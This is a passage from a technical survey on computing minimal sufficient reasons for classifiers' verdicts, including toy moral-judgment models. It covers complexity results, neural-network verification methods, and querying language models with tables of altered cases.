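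These results explain why researchers usually settle for a minimal reason instead of a smallest one. For a network with 100 features, deletion calls a solver at most 100 times, and no call has to search through possible reasons. In the table, the smallest change that would flip a verdict is also easier to find than the smallest set of facts that guarantees the verdict, for trees and for networks. Someone who mainly wants to know what to do differently may not need the harder computation.

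All the results concern the worst case. A solver may answer many real questions quickly, and measured times for neural networks depend heavily on the verification program. But Barceló and colleagues found that the problem is hard even for networks with a small, fixed number of layers.

### Converting the model first

If people will ask about many verdicts of the same model, it can help to convert the model once into a form that makes each explanation quick to compute. Darwiche and Hirth use logical circuits in which every "or" is a choice about one feature, and parts joined by "and" never share a feature. They compute the complete reason for a verdict, which combines all its minimal sufficient reasons, in time proportional to the size of the circuit, no matter how many reasons there are.

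The model of wrongdoing shows how this works. With H, D, P and R for harm, deception, a broken promise and rudeness, we can write it as a choice about harm:

(H ∧ (D ∨ P ∨ R)) ∨ (¬H ∧ D ∧ P)

A harmful act needs one further fault to be wrong, and a harmless one needs both deception and a broken promise. The program first adds what the two branches have in common, namely acts that would be wrong with or without the harm. Here that is D ∧ P:

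(H ∧ (D ∨ P ∨ R)) ∨ (¬H ∧ D ∧ P) ∨ (D ∧ P)

Then it deletes whatever is false of the case. If all four features are present, only ¬H is false, which leaves

(H ∧ (D ∨ P ∨ R)) ∨ (D ∧ P)

This contains exactly the four minimal sufficient reasons found earlier: harm with any one of the other three features, or deception with the broken promise. Without the added part, deleting the harmless branch would have lost the reason that combines deception and the broken promise. A full circuit also splits D ∨ P ∨ R into choices about single features, which the program treats the same way.

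The program can use the result to answer other questions without listing the reasons. For example, to find out whether harm is essential to the verdict, it sets H to false and checks whether the formula can still be true. It can, if D and P are both true, so harm is not essential. Darwiche and Hirth's test for whether a decision depends on a protected feature, such as coming from a rich hometown, is equally fast.

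Converting the model into one of these circuits is the hard step. Checking sufficiency is easy on such a circuit but co-NP-complete for multilayer networks, so if a program could always convert a network in polynomial time, P would equal NP. Some models will take too long to convert, or will turn into circuits too large to use.

### Listing every reason

A complete list of minimal sufficient reasons can be very long. Bassan and colleagues discuss a model that gives its verdict when more than half of its features are present. If it has 21 features and all are present, any 11 of them form a minimal sufficient reason, so there are 352,716 in total. Even decision trees can have exponentially many such reasons.

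A user might instead ask for a few reasons and stop when satisfied. *On the Complexity of Enumerating Prime Implicants from Decision-DNNF Circuits* (de Colnet and Marquis, 2023) gives an algorithm for the kind of circuit that Darwiche and Hirth use. It produces any number k of the circuit's prime implicants in time polynomial in k and the size of the circuit. However, only the prime implicants that are true of the case are sufficient reasons for its verdict.

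Listing just these seems to be harder. The algorithm for prime implicants builds its list from the lists for smaller parts of the circuit, which are never longer than the final one. But a part of the circuit can have more sufficient reasons than the whole, so the program may spend most of its time on reasons that don't end up in the final list. de Colnet and Marquis proved that a method that always ran in time polynomial in the size of the circuit and the length of the list would also settle a long-standing open question about listing minimal hitting sets. They take this as evidence that no such method exists.

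### Why permission has more reasons than prohibition

Under the do-no-harm principle, the ethical reasoner HERA permits an act if every consequence is either not bad or not caused by the act. Suppose there are m consequences whose badness and causes can vary independently. Write Bᵢ for "consequence i is bad" and Cᵢ for "the act causes consequence i". The formula for permission is

(¬B₁ ∨ ¬C₁) ∧ (¬B₂ ∨ ¬C₂) ∧ … ∧ (¬Bₘ ∨ ¬Cₘ)

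A prime implicant takes one statement from each bracket. With two choices in each of m brackets, there are 2ᵐ prime implicants, each m statements long. Prohibition is the negation of this formula:

(B₁ ∧ C₁) ∨ (B₂ ∧ C₂) ∨ … ∨ (Bₘ ∧ Cₘ)

Here each bracket is itself a prime implicant, so there are only m prime implicants, each with two statements. With ten consequences, permission has 1,024 prime implicants and prohibition has 10.

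The number of sufficient reasons for an act's verdict depends on the facts. A permitted act has two options for each consequence that is neither bad nor caused by the act, and one option for each of the rest, so each consequence of the first kind doubles the number of reasons. In the trolley problem with one person on each track, refraining has two sufficient reasons because only person 2's survival is neither bad nor caused by refraining. If there are ten consequences, and the act causes none of them and none is bad, it has all 1,024 possible reasons. An act that causes exactly one bad consequence has a single reason for being forbidden.

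This matches a familiar difference between accusing and acquitting, since one proven harm is enough to condemn an act under this principle, but clearing it means dealing with every possible harm. But the 1,024 reasons contain no more information than the ten brackets, which anyone can read in a minute. Finding a smallest reason is also easy, because a program can pick any true statement from each bracket and all the reasons have ten statements.

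The number is large partly because HERA's vocabulary treats "the act causes this" and "this is bad" as separate features. In the bachelor's thesis on computing reasons, Möllney proposed combining them into a single feature. Permission then has one prime implicant instead of 1,024, namely that none of the ten consequences is both bad and caused by the act. Prohibition still has ten prime implicants.

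HERA searches for all the prime implicants. Lindner and Möllney report that it explains very quickly why refraining is permissible under do-no-harm, but takes several minutes on an ordinary desktop computer to explain the same case under the principle of double effect. They attribute this to the difficulty of finding a prime implicant and the potentially exponential number of them. Deletion could avoid much of this work when a user wants only one reason. HERA has already determined which statements are true of the situation, so it could start from those and remove them one by one. With ten consequences, this would take at most 20 checks.

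Lindner and Möllney suggest using the structure of the principles instead. In a 2-CNF formula, every bracket contains at most two statements joined by "or". In a Horn formula, every bracket contains at most one statement without a "not". A solver can check in polynomial time whether a formula of either kind can be true. The do-no-harm formula is both 2-CNF and Horn.

This helps most with prohibition. To check whether some facts are enough to forbid an act, a solver assumes those facts and tries to make the formula for permission true. If it can't, the facts are sufficient. Permission needs no solver, because the program only has to check that the facts include a statement from every bracket. But double effect requires the agent to intend something good, and a bracket that lists three or more possible goods fits neither pattern. A faster solver also can't shorten a list of 1,024 reasons.

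### Why "almost always" is harder than "always"

A reason that strictly guarantees the verdict can be long. Probabilistic reasons, which preserve the verdict with, say, 85% probability, are often shorter, but the deletion algorithm no longer works for them.

In the version of the wrongful act where the agent kept the promise, harm alone preserves the verdict "wrong" in seven of eight combinations of the other features, or 87.5% if all combinations are equally likely. Adding the true fact that the agent kept the promise lowers the figure to 75%, because the model then gives the verdict "wrong" only if the harmful act is also deceptive or rude. The reason was good enough before the fact was added, and now it isn't. This can happen because the percentage is an average over cases, which can fall when a further fact rules some of them out. It can't happen with strict reasons, because a verdict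 that is the same in every altered case is also the same in the cases that remain.

Computer scientists say that probabilistic sufficiency is not monotonic. The earlier rule that two equal colleagues must either both get a bonus or both go without shows how this can make deletion fail. Suppose each colleague has an independent 20% chance of getting a bonus, and both got one. We want a reason that preserves the verdict "permissible" with a probability of at least 60%.

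| Facts held fixed | Probability of "permissible" |
|---|---|
| Both bonuses | 100% |
| One bonus | 20% |
| Nothing | 68% |

The deletion algorithm starts with both bonuses and stops there because it can't remove either one alone. But removing both would have worked, because most of the time neither colleague gets a bonus and the rule is satisfied. To be sure that a probabilistic reason is minimal, a program may have to try removing whole groups of facts, and the number of groups grows exponentially with the number of facts.

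*On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees* (2022) proves that finding a minimal probabilistic reason is NP-hard even for a decision tree, although a simple polynomial-time algorithm finds a minimal strict one. The paper also identifies exceptions, including trees in which changing a feature in one direction can only push the verdict one way.

Approximating the smallest probabilistic reason is also hard. *Inapproximability of sufficient reasons for decision trees* (2023) proves this for trees, under an assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. It also describes a stronger result for logical circuits, where it is NP-hard to tell those that have a very short and very reliable reason from those where even an unreliable reason must include almost every feature.

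Checking a probabilistic reason can also be harder than checking a strict one, because it involves counting cases. For perceptrons, checking strict sufficiency takes polynomial time, but exact counting is #P-complete. Barceló and colleagues found that counting is fast if the weights are small whole numbers, as they are in the model of wrongdoing, and that a program can efficiently approximate the count for any perceptron. Neither result applies to multilayer networks.

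### Explaining the model instead of the case

Bassan and colleagues found that some of these problems become easier if the explanation covers the model's verdicts in general. Their global reasons are sets of features, such as harm and deception, without particular values. A set's score is the probability that two cases drawn at random get the same verdict, given that they agree on every feature in the set. If all sixteen cases in the model of wrongdoing are equally likely, harm and deception together score 78%.

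This score never falls when we add a feature. For the rule about bonuses, two random cases get the same verdict 56% of the time. If they agree on whether the first colleague gets a bonus, the figure rises to 68%, and if they agree on both colleagues, it is 100%. Bassan and colleagues proved that the same is true of every model and every probability distribution. For a yes-or-no feature and two possible verdicts, adding the feature raises the score by the average of

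2p(1 − p)(a − b)²

where p is the probability that the feature is present, and a and b are the probabilities of one of the verdicts when it is present and absent. All three can depend on the features already in the set. A square can't be negative, so neither can the increase. With p = 0.2, a = 0.2 and b = 0.8, the increase is about 0.12, which is the step from 56% to 68%.

Deletion therefore works again. If the probabilities come from a fixed dataset, it finds a minimal global reason in polynomial time for any model that gives its verdicts in polynomial time, including neural networks. The equivalent problem for a single case is NP-hard for neural networks and for models that combine many decision trees. The difference is even larger when the goal is to find the smallest reason. If the features are also independent, a simple algorithm finds a global reason whose size is within a known factor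 of the smallest. For a single case, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any such factor unless P equals NP.

But someone whose act the model condemned would learn from a global reason only that harm and deception usually matter a great deal, and could not tell whether they were enough in this case. Requiring a score of 100% doesn't solve the problem, because the set must then include every feature that ever makes a difference, which means all four in the model of wrongdoing.

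Calautti, Malizia and Molinaro (2026), in *Explaining Classification Through Global Sufficient Reasons and its Complexity*, use "global sufficient reason" in a different sense, to mean a condition that guarantees a particular verdict for every case that meets it, such as "Any act that harms and deceives is wrong." Their conditions can also say that two features have the same value or different values, and they look for conditions that cover as many cases as possible. Conditions that compare features suit the rule about bonuses. A minimal sufficient reason for permitting two bonuses has to mention that both colleagues got one, and a separate reason covers the case where neither did. "The colleagues are treated alike" covers both cases and is closer to the rule's purpose.

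The richer language makes checking harder for some models. A program can check an ordinary sufficient reason in polynomial time for decision diagrams, which are like trees except that branches can rejoin. Calautti and colleagues proved that this check becomes co-NP-complete once conditions can require features to be equal. Each path in these diagrams tests a feature at most once, which keeps the diagrams simple, but a condition can get around that limit by requiring several features to be copies of one another. Together, the diagram and the condition can then express formulas as hard to check as those a neural network can represent. The check stays easy for perceptrons even with these conditions.

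## Can minimal sufficient reasons be proved for neural networks?

Minimal sufficient reasons can be proved for small neural networks. Checking a sufficient reason is co-NP-complete for multilayer networks, but that describes the worst case, and a solver can often finish real checks in seconds. In *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026) trained a network on each of 21 public datasets and used a solver to explain 3,755 of the networks' predictions. The largest network had 1,121 adjustable parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Since 2019, researchers have tried to close this gap by making the checks faster, weakening the guarantee, or building networks that are easier to explain.

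### From a sufficiency check to a query

A set of facts S is sufficient for a neural network's verdict on a case if every input within the allowed range that agrees with the case on S gets the same verdict. A verifier is a program that searches for a counterexample or tries to prove that there is none.

A network small enough to verify by hand has three inputs (harm, deception and a broken promise, each 0 or 1), two hidden units and a score:

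A = max(0, harm + deception)

B = max(0, deception − broken promise)

score = A − B

The verdict is "wrong" if the score is at least 1. Checking all eight possible cases shows that the verdict is "wrong" for every act that does harm and every act that both deceives and breaks a promise. An act with all three features therefore has two minimal sufficient reasons, {harm} and {deception, broken promise}.

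With more inputs we could not check every case, so a verifier has to handle whole ranges of inputs at once. The simplest way is to carry intervals through the network. Suppose we fix harm at 1 and let the other two features take any value from 0 to 1. Then A lies between 1 and 2. The difference inside B lies between −1 and 1, so B lies between 0 and 1. The lowest possible score seems to be 1 − 1 = 0, which is below the threshold.

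| Facts held fixed | A | B | Score | Proved sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | no |
| Harm, deception | 2 | 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | yes |
| Deception, broken promise | 1 to 2 | 0 | 1 to 2 | yes |
| Deception | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 | no |

Suppose the deletion algorithm uses these bounds and tests the broken promise first. It drops the promise, because harm and deception are provably sufficient. It then keeps deception because it can't prove that harm alone is sufficient, and keeps harm because it can't prove that deception alone is sufficient. The result, {harm, deception}, is a sufficient reason, since every act with those two features gets the verdict "wrong". But it is not minimal, because harm alone is sufficient.

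The bounds are too loose because they treat the two units as independent. A is 1 only if there is no deception and B is 1 only if there is, so they can't both be 1. A score of 0 therefore can't occur when there is harm.

Linear bounds are tighter. Instead of a fixed interval for each unit, they give a formula in terms of the inputs, so that some of the shared dependence cancels out. Here B is never more than (deception − broken promise + 1)/2. With harm fixed at 1, the score is therefore at least

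1 + deception − (deception − broken promise + 1)/2 = ½ + (deception + broken promise)/2

which is never below ½. This is better than 0 but still short of 1.

An exact proof considers two cases, one with B switched on and one with it off. If B is on, it equals deception minus the broken promise, and the score is 1 plus the broken promise. If B is off, it is 0, and the score is 1 plus deception. The score is at least 1 in both cases, so harm alone is sufficient. Each additional unit can double the number of cases, which is why exact methods struggle with large networks.

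Verification researchers call a method sound if everything it certifies is true, and complete if it can certify everything that is true. Interval and linear bounds are sound but incomplete. An explanation computed with them is still true, but it may be longer than necessary because the program may keep facts that it could have dropped.

### Exact methods

The 2019 method of Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva splits on units in this way. It writes the network as linear equations and inequalities, with a yes-or-no variable showing whether each hidden unit is on, then runs the deletion algorithm with a solver for such constraints. VeriX (2023) instead used a specialised verifier for neural networks, let pixels change only slightly, and tested them in order of how strongly they affected the output. VeriX+ (2024) saved time by testing whole blocks of pixels at once.

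Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026), in *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, aim to speed up the 2019 method by computing interval bounds before each call to the solver. If the bounds prove that a feature is unnecessary, the program drops it without calling the solver. If they don't, they may still show that some hidden units are always on or always off while the remaining facts are fixed, which leaves the solver fewer units to split on. The reasons are the same as those of the original method, so they are still minimal.

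Gomes and colleagues tested networks of 3 to 8 layers with 3 to 16 units in each. For 180 images of handwritten digits with 64 pixels each, the total time for their largest network fell from 3,505 seconds to 376. They also used 20 images from MNIST, a larger set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each. On a network with six layers of eight units, the total time for these images fell from 9,171 seconds to 2,513, or about two minutes per image. On smaller networks, the extra work often took more time than it saved. With four layers of eight units, for example, the MNIST total rose from 1,456 seconds to 2,444.

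They also report that solver time on the larger MNIST network fell from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. This is hard to reconcile with their algorithm, which must call the solver for every pixel it keeps in a reason, so the total times are safer to rely on.

*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) speeds up the solver by splitting an input's range in half and checking each half separately. A set of facts is sufficient only if it passes in both halves, so a counterexample in either half rules it out. Narrower ranges give tighter bounds. In the three-input network, splitting on deception would even let interval bounds prove that harm is sufficient. Without deception, A is 1 and B is 0, so the score is 1. With deception, A is 2 and B is at most 1, so the score is at least 1.

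Queiroz and colleagues tested this on networks with 16 units per hidden layer. The table gives the total time in seconds to explain a fixed set of cases, first without slicing and then with three features sliced.

| Dataset (features) | 2 hidden layers | 3 hidden layers | 4 hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass (9) | 6 / 7 | 39 / 50 | 218 / 171 |
| Heart-Statlog (13) | 10 / 13 | 70 / 59 | 3,318 / 1,974 |
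| Australian (14) | 32 / 34 | 150 / 153 | 6,156 / 3,867 |
| Hepatitis (19) | 4 / 10 | 16 / 19 | 463 / 626 |
| Auto (25) | 13 / 14 | 56 / 51 | 387 / 460 |

Slicing cut the running time by up to 40% on the deepest networks, but it often made the computation slower. Depth has a much larger effect. On the Australian dataset, going from two hidden layers to four multiplied the time by about 190, even though it only doubled the number of hidden units, from 32 to 64.

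Even when the proofs are quick, minimal sufficient reasons can be too long to explain much, although they are true of the network. The 2026 study by Ignatiev and colleagues used networks with two hidden layers, of 16 and 8 units, and let the features vary over their whole range. The minimal sufficient reasons had 19.7 features on average, with a median of 15, while the datasets averaged 27 features.

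The same study offers a shorter explanation for people who want to know what to change. A contrastive reason guarantees only that some change to its features will flip the verdict if everything else stays the same. Ignatiev and colleagues add the facts that must stay in place to guarantee the new verdict. For example, the three-input network permits an act that is deceptive but harmless and breaks no promise. Breaking a promise would make the act wrong as long as it stayed deceptive, whether or not it also did harm. Doing harm would make it wrong regardless of the other two facts.

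To compute this, the program first finds a contrastive reason and a specific changed case with the new verdict. It then looks for a minimal sufficient reason for that verdict in the changed case. Ignatiev and colleagues proved that at least one such reason always includes all the changed features, so the program only has to test the others. For the 3,755 predictions, this took 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. The explanations changed 2.1 features on average and required another 20.6 to stay fixed. Someone who acts on the advice can focus on the two changes as long as the other facts stay the same.

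### Larger networks and smaller guarantees

For image classifiers, researchers usually let each pixel change only slightly. In symbols, S is sufficient within a distance ε of the case x if the verdict stays the same for every input z that agrees with x on S and satisfies

|zᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every feature i.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) used this restriction to explain networks too large for exact methods. Their program, also called FAME, relies on linear bounds and can drop many features at a time.

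Dropping several features at once is risky if a program has only tested them one by one. In the three-input case where all the features are present, the verdict holds if either harm or the broken promise is dropped, but not if both are. FAME avoids this mistake by calculating the most that varying each feature could lower the bound on the score. It drops features only while the sum of these amounts stays within the margin by which the verdict is safe.

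With all three inputs free to vary between 0 and 1, the linear bound on the score is

harm + deception/2 + broken promise/2 − ½

In the actual case this comes to 1.5, which is 0.5 above the threshold. Varying harm could lower it by 1, and varying deception or the promise could lower it by 0.5 each. FAME can therefore drop deception or the promise, but not both, so it ends up with harm and one other fact, which is again a valid reason but too long.

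When there are more than two possible verdicts, each rival verdict has its own margin, and finding the largest set of features to drop is NP-hard. FAME therefore starts with the features that use up the least margin. In a single round, this came within nine features of the best possible choice on average, in about a tenth of the time. After each round, FAME recalculates the bounds for inputs in which only a limited number of further features change. These bounds are tighter, so it can often drop more features.

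Once FAME can't drop any more features, a complete verifier can find which of the remaining ones are unnecessary. Boumazouza and colleagues first look for features that can flip the verdict on their own. These belong to every sufficient reason, so they need no further testing. VeriX+ then tests the rest exactly.

They compared this with VeriX+ alone on four networks that recognise handwritten digits or ten kinds of traffic sign. The fully connected network for digits has two hidden layers of ten units and about 8,000 parameters. Digit pixels could change by up to 0.05 and traffic-sign pixels by up to 0.01, where 1 is the full range of brightness. Each cell gives the average number of features in a reason and the average time to find it.

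| Network | VeriX+ alone | FAME alone | FAME, then VeriX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, fully connected | 280 (13.9 s) | 225 (8.8 s) | 224 (13.7 s) |
| Digits, convolutional | 160 (56.7 s) | 122 (5.6 s) | 114 (33.8 s) |
| Traffic signs, fully connected | 313 (56.2 s) | 333 (5.3 s) | 333 (9.3 s) |
| Traffic signs, convolutional | 338 (185.0 s) | 322 (7.4 s) | 322 (138.1 s) |

FAME was faster than VeriX+ on all four networks and found shorter reasons on three. On the fourth, the fully connected network for traffic signs, its reasons were about 20 features longer. FAME's reasons can be shorter than those of VeriX+ even before the exact step, because the length of a minimal reason depends on the order in which VeriX+ tests the pixels.

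Boumazouza and colleagues also explained a deeper network, ResNet-2B, which sorts small colour photographs into ten kinds of object. It has five convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, which alone have about 103,000 weights. Exact methods ran out of time or memory. FAME's first round dropped only about 5 of the 1,024 pixels, because bounds become looser with every layer. Repeated rounds dropped 476 pixels on average and took 32 minutes per image on a data-centre GPU. The paper gives a lower figure, 241, for the complete procedure, although the final step should only increase the number dropped. Either way, the reason still contains more than half of the image.

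The guarantee for these photographs applies to brightness changes of at most 2 steps out of 255, which a person would hardly see. It does not establish what would happen if someone covered the other pixels or replaced the background.

Such a guarantee can mean little for facts about an act, as the three-input network shows. Suppose all three features are present and each may drop from 1 to 0.95. The score is then at least 1.9, so the verdict is "wrong" even if we hold no feature fixed, and the only minimal sufficient reason is the empty set. The same is true for every ε up to 0.5. But a fact that is either true or false can't change by such a small amount.

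Empty reasons also occur in practice. In *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) report that the smallest sufficient reasons for a model of diabetes contained 0.62 features on average when ε was 0.1. Reasons contain only whole features, so at least 38% of them must have been empty. A patient can learn from an empty reason that the prediction is stable, but not what it was based on.

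Widening the range makes the reasons longer and more informative. For a model of heart disease with 13 features, Refaeli and colleagues first let the numerical measurements change by 0.1 of a standard deviation, then let them take any value within the range of the training data. The average reason grew from about four features (29%) to about eight (61%). Their method still solved 60 of the 61 cases, taking about five minutes per case on average.

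### Networks that are easier to explain

Another approach is to choose a network whose structure makes proofs cheap. A neural additive model gives each feature its own small network and adds up their outputs:

f(x) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

The model reaches a yes-or-no verdict by comparing the total with a threshold. The weighted sum of harm, deception, a broken promise and rudeness is a simple case in which each feature contributes a fixed number of points. An additive network could instead learn a curve, so that a severe harm, for example, counts for much more than ten trivial ones.

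In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2026) use this structure to find a smallest sufficient reason, not merely a minimal one. For each feature, a verifier works out how far changing it could push the total towards the opposite verdict. These checks are quick because each involves a network with a single input, and they can all run at the same time. The program then ranks the features by this amount and uses binary search to find how many from the top are needed. If ten features are enough and five are not, it tries seven or eight next, so 1,000 features would need only about ten checks of the whole model.

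To put the features in order, the verifier only has to narrow its estimates of each feature's largest possible effect until they no longer overlap. It doesn't have to find the exact values.

Bassan and colleagues compared this with the deletion algorithm, which tested features in a fixed order or from least to most sensitive. Each cell gives the average length of a reason and the average time.

| Dataset | Ranking method | Deletion, fixed order | Deletion by sensitivity |
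|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 4.0 (36 s) | 16.6 (635 s) | 16.3 (637 s) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133 s) | 12.4 (474 s) | 3.8 (408 s) |
| Home-equity loans | 5.6 (318 s) | 15.6 (146 s) | 9.5 (250 s) |

A minimal reason can be much longer than the smallest one, depending on the order in which features are tested. In the fixed-order column, the reason for breast cancer was four times as long as the smallest one.

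People usually interpret additive models by plotting each feature's curve. Points sampled from a curve can't prove that a reason is sufficient, because a narrow dip between two of them can be enough to reverse the verdict. When Bassan and colleagues replaced every verifier query with 1,000 evenly spaced samples from the curve, the time fell to between 5 and 7 seconds, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of the resulting reasons for the credit data and 25% for the home-equity loans.

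The main drawback of additive models is that no feature can change the effect of another. They can't represent the rule that two colleagues' bonuses must match, because whether a bonus for one counts for or against permission depends on what the other gets. Many moral considerations interact in this way. For instance, a patient's consent can make it permissible for a surgeon to cut them.

Refaeli and colleagues therefore studied models that add up the outputs of small networks, each with two or more inputs. They proved that finding a smallest sufficient reason for these models is as hard as for neural networks in general, even with a fixed limit on how many features each small network can combine. They offer two ways around this.

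One approach is to require a stronger kind of sufficiency, in which a feature that we haven't fixed can take different values in different parts of the model. In the three-input network, A combines harm and deception, and B combines deception and the broken promise. If we fix only harm, A can be given "no deception" while B is given "deception without a broken promise". The score is then 0, so harm alone isn't strongly sufficient, although it is sufficient in the ordinary sense. This repeats the mistake in the interval bounds, but deliberately, because it lets a program analyse each part separately. Any strongly sufficient reason is also sufficient in the ordinary sense, but a shorter ordinary reason may exist.

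In their example, the model predicted that a patient was free of heart disease. They found a reason with five features, including the type of chest pain and the result of a resting ECG, while deletion returned one with eight. They state that no explanation with four or fewer features exists, but their method shows this only for strong sufficiency.

The other way around the problem keeps ordinary sufficiency but limits which features can interact. The program puts any two features that share a part of the model in the same group. If the groups are small, it can analyse each one exactly and combine the results. On each of nine datasets with 8 to 30 features, this gave shorter reasons on average than deletion. For COMPAS, which records whether defendants reoffended, a reason had 2.6 of the 13 features on average and took 40 seconds to find, compared with 4.1 features and 22 minutes for deletion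 in a fixed order.

The interactions improved accuracy only a little. On COMPAS it rose from 66.5% without them to 68.0% with small groups of features, and on heart disease it stayed the same. More complex interactions soon made explanations slow to compute. When the parts of a model for predicting bicycle hire could combine four features, the program found an explanation within an hour for only 32% of cases.

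### Networks trained to give their own reasons

A network can also learn to output a prediction together with a set of features meant to be sufficient for it, as Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025) proposed in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*. During training, the network receives the input a second time with the features outside this set replaced, and the training procedure penalises it if the prediction changes. A further penalty for including too many features keeps the explanation short.

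After training, an explanation takes no longer than a prediction, and because the approach doesn't use a verifier, it can work on networks that are far too large to verify. But the network only learns a tendency to mark sufficient sets. Training rewards it for marking features that keep the prediction unchanged under the replacements of the other features tried during training, so a different replacement could still change the prediction in a new case. The marked set may also contain features that could be removed while leaving it sufficient.

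Training and proof can be combined when the network is small enough. A verifier could check with one query whether the marked set is sufficient. If it is, the deletion algorithm could start from that set instead of the full list of features. If the check fails, the explanation is only a rationale, because the marked features have not been shown to guarantee the verdict.

Unlike post hoc methods, this kind of training also changes the model being explained. A network trained to give short reasons may come to rely on fewer considerations in its moral verdicts, which would make its explanations simpler and its verdicts cruder.

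### Reasons inside the network

If the inputs are pixels, a reason might be easier to understand when stated in terms of what the network detects in them. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) takes this approach for image classifiers that compare parts of an image with learned examples, called prototypes. The usual explanation from such a network might be that a bird is a sparrow because its wing resembles the sparrow wing in a prototype. The paper shows that these explanations can mislead, since two images may have the same explanation but different predictions. It replaces them with conditions on the network's internal values that provably guarantee the prediction.

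In the three-input network, for example, A is 2 and B is 0 when all three features are present. If we fix only A at 2, the score is at least 1 for any value of B between 0 and 1. If we fix only B at 0, A could be 0 and the score would fall below the threshold. The only minimal sufficient reason in terms of hidden units is therefore that A is 2.

This internal reason still has to be translated into facts about the act. A is 2 only if the act is both harmful and deceptive, so the reason corresponds to {harm, deception}, which is longer than necessary. We can translate it only because we know the formula for A. In a larger network, somebody would have to establish what an internal value represents, and the proof doesn't cover that. The proof shows that a certain pattern of internal values always leads to the verdict "wrong", but we would need separate evidence to call that pattern "betrayal".

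### What stands in the way for moral verdicts

People usually ask AI systems moral questions in ordinary language. A language model converts each piece of text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, and a reason made of single numbers from that list would mean nothing to a reader. Treating each word as one feature is more promising. In *On Guaranteed Optimal Robust Explanations for NLP Models*, La Malfa and colleagues (2021) did this for texts of up to 100 words, finding sets of words that provably suffice for a model's judgment that a text is positive or negative.

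Their guarantee holds as long as the embeddings of the other words stay within a limited region. Some points in that region correspond to similar words, but many correspond to no word. If a classifier labels "She lied to her brother about the money" as wrong, we might learn that "lied" is sufficient as long as "brother" is replaced only by words with nearby embeddings. We wouldn't learn whether the verdict would stay the same if she had lied to a kidnapper, or if the sentence added that the lie saved her brother's life. Those are the alternatives that matter morally, and they are far from the original in wording and length.

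The other obstacle is model size. Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification does not yet scale to state-of-the-art models, although verifiers are improving quickly. They add that even complete verifiers often work with numerical tolerances and time limits. If a check runs out of time, the program can keep the feature to be safe, so the reason is still valid but may not be minimal.

Programs can already prove minimal sufficient reasons for a small network that judges acts from a short list of named facts, and the proofs hold over the full range of its features. The heart-disease and COMPAS models take 13 features each, and a moral classifier with inputs such as harm, consent and a broken promise need not be any larger. But someone, or another model, would first have to decide from the story whether there was consent, and the proof would not cover that decision.

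## Can the reasons be found by questioning a language model about altered cases?

Verifiers cannot analyze large language models, but anyone who can use such a model can ask it about altered cases. If we choose a short list of features, we can write a short text describing each combination, ask the model for a verdict on each and record the answers in a table. A program can then compute minimal sufficient reasons from the table without any information about the network. These reasons are exact only for the cases in the table, and only if the model's answers are stable.

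No published study seems to have computed minimal sufficient reasons for a language model's moral verdicts, from either a complete table of altered cases or a sample of them. The nearest work either scores, one at a time, the factors that models cite, or uses complete tables for another purpose. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) describes datasets that contain every combination of a few features. The researchers wrote each combination as a text and collected a model's prediction for it, so they knew exactly which changes would flip a prediction. They used these results to check the changes that models themselves proposed. They did not compute sufficient reasons, but the same kind of table would supply those too.

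### Reading reasons off a table

Suppose Anna refuses to lend her brother money, telling him that she has none to spare. Three features can vary: whether this is a lie, whether she had promised him the loan, and whether he goes hungry without it. That gives eight short stories. We ask a model ten times whether Anna acted wrongly in each, and get these invented results:

| Lie | Broken promise | Hunger | "Wrong" verdicts out of 10 |
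|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | 10 |
| yes | yes | no | 10 |
| yes | no | yes | 10 |
| yes | no | no | 9 |
| no | yes | yes | 10 |
| no | yes | no | 6 |
| no | no | yes | 2 |
| no | no | no | 0 |

To explain the verdict on the first story, we look for sets of facts that always come with the verdict "wrong". If we take the model's majority answer as its verdict on each story, the lie is sufficient, because all four stories with a lie are judged "wrong". The broken promise is also sufficient. Hunger isn't, because the model mostly excuses Anna when she is hungry but honest and never promised anything.

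But one of the stories with a broken promise got only six votes out of ten, which is close to a coin toss. If we demand more agreement before counting a verdict as "wrong", the reasons change:

| Votes required | Minimal sufficient reasons |
|---|---|
| 6 of 10 | {lie}, {broken promise} |
| 9 of 10 | {lie}, {broken promise, hunger} |
| 10 of 10 | {lie, broken promise}, {lie, hunger}, {broken promise, hunger} |

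Whoever runs the test should therefore set the required number of votes beforehand. Otherwise they could try several numbers and report the one that gives the most respectable reason.

### How many questions it takes

If a case has eight yes-or-no features, checking whether two of them are sufficient means holding those two fixed and varying the other six. That gives 64 cases, or 640 questions if each case is asked ten times. The check can stop at the first counterexample. A complete table of all 256 cases takes 2,560 questions, only four times as many, and shows which sets of features are sufficient for the verdict in each case.

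| Yes-or-no features | Cases to check a two-feature set | Cases in the full table | Full table with ten repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 160 |
| 8 | 64 | 256 | 2,560 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 4,096 | 40,960 |
| 20 | 262,144 | 1,048,576 | 10,485,760 |

The calls cost less than one might expect from these numbers. *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how well language models can investigate an access-control policy, reports a cost of $3.35 for 10,190 calls to Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, a small commercial model. At that rate, the table for eight features would cost less than a dollar and the one for 20 features about $3,400. Larger models cost more, but money isn't the main obstacle when the list of features is short.

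### When the answers vary

Ten identical answers to one question are weak evidence that a model rarely gives the opposite verdict. A model that gives the opposite verdict a quarter of the time will still produce ten identical answers in about one in 18 sets of ten. To be 95% confident that the opposite verdict comes up less than 1% of the time, we would need about 300 identical answers.

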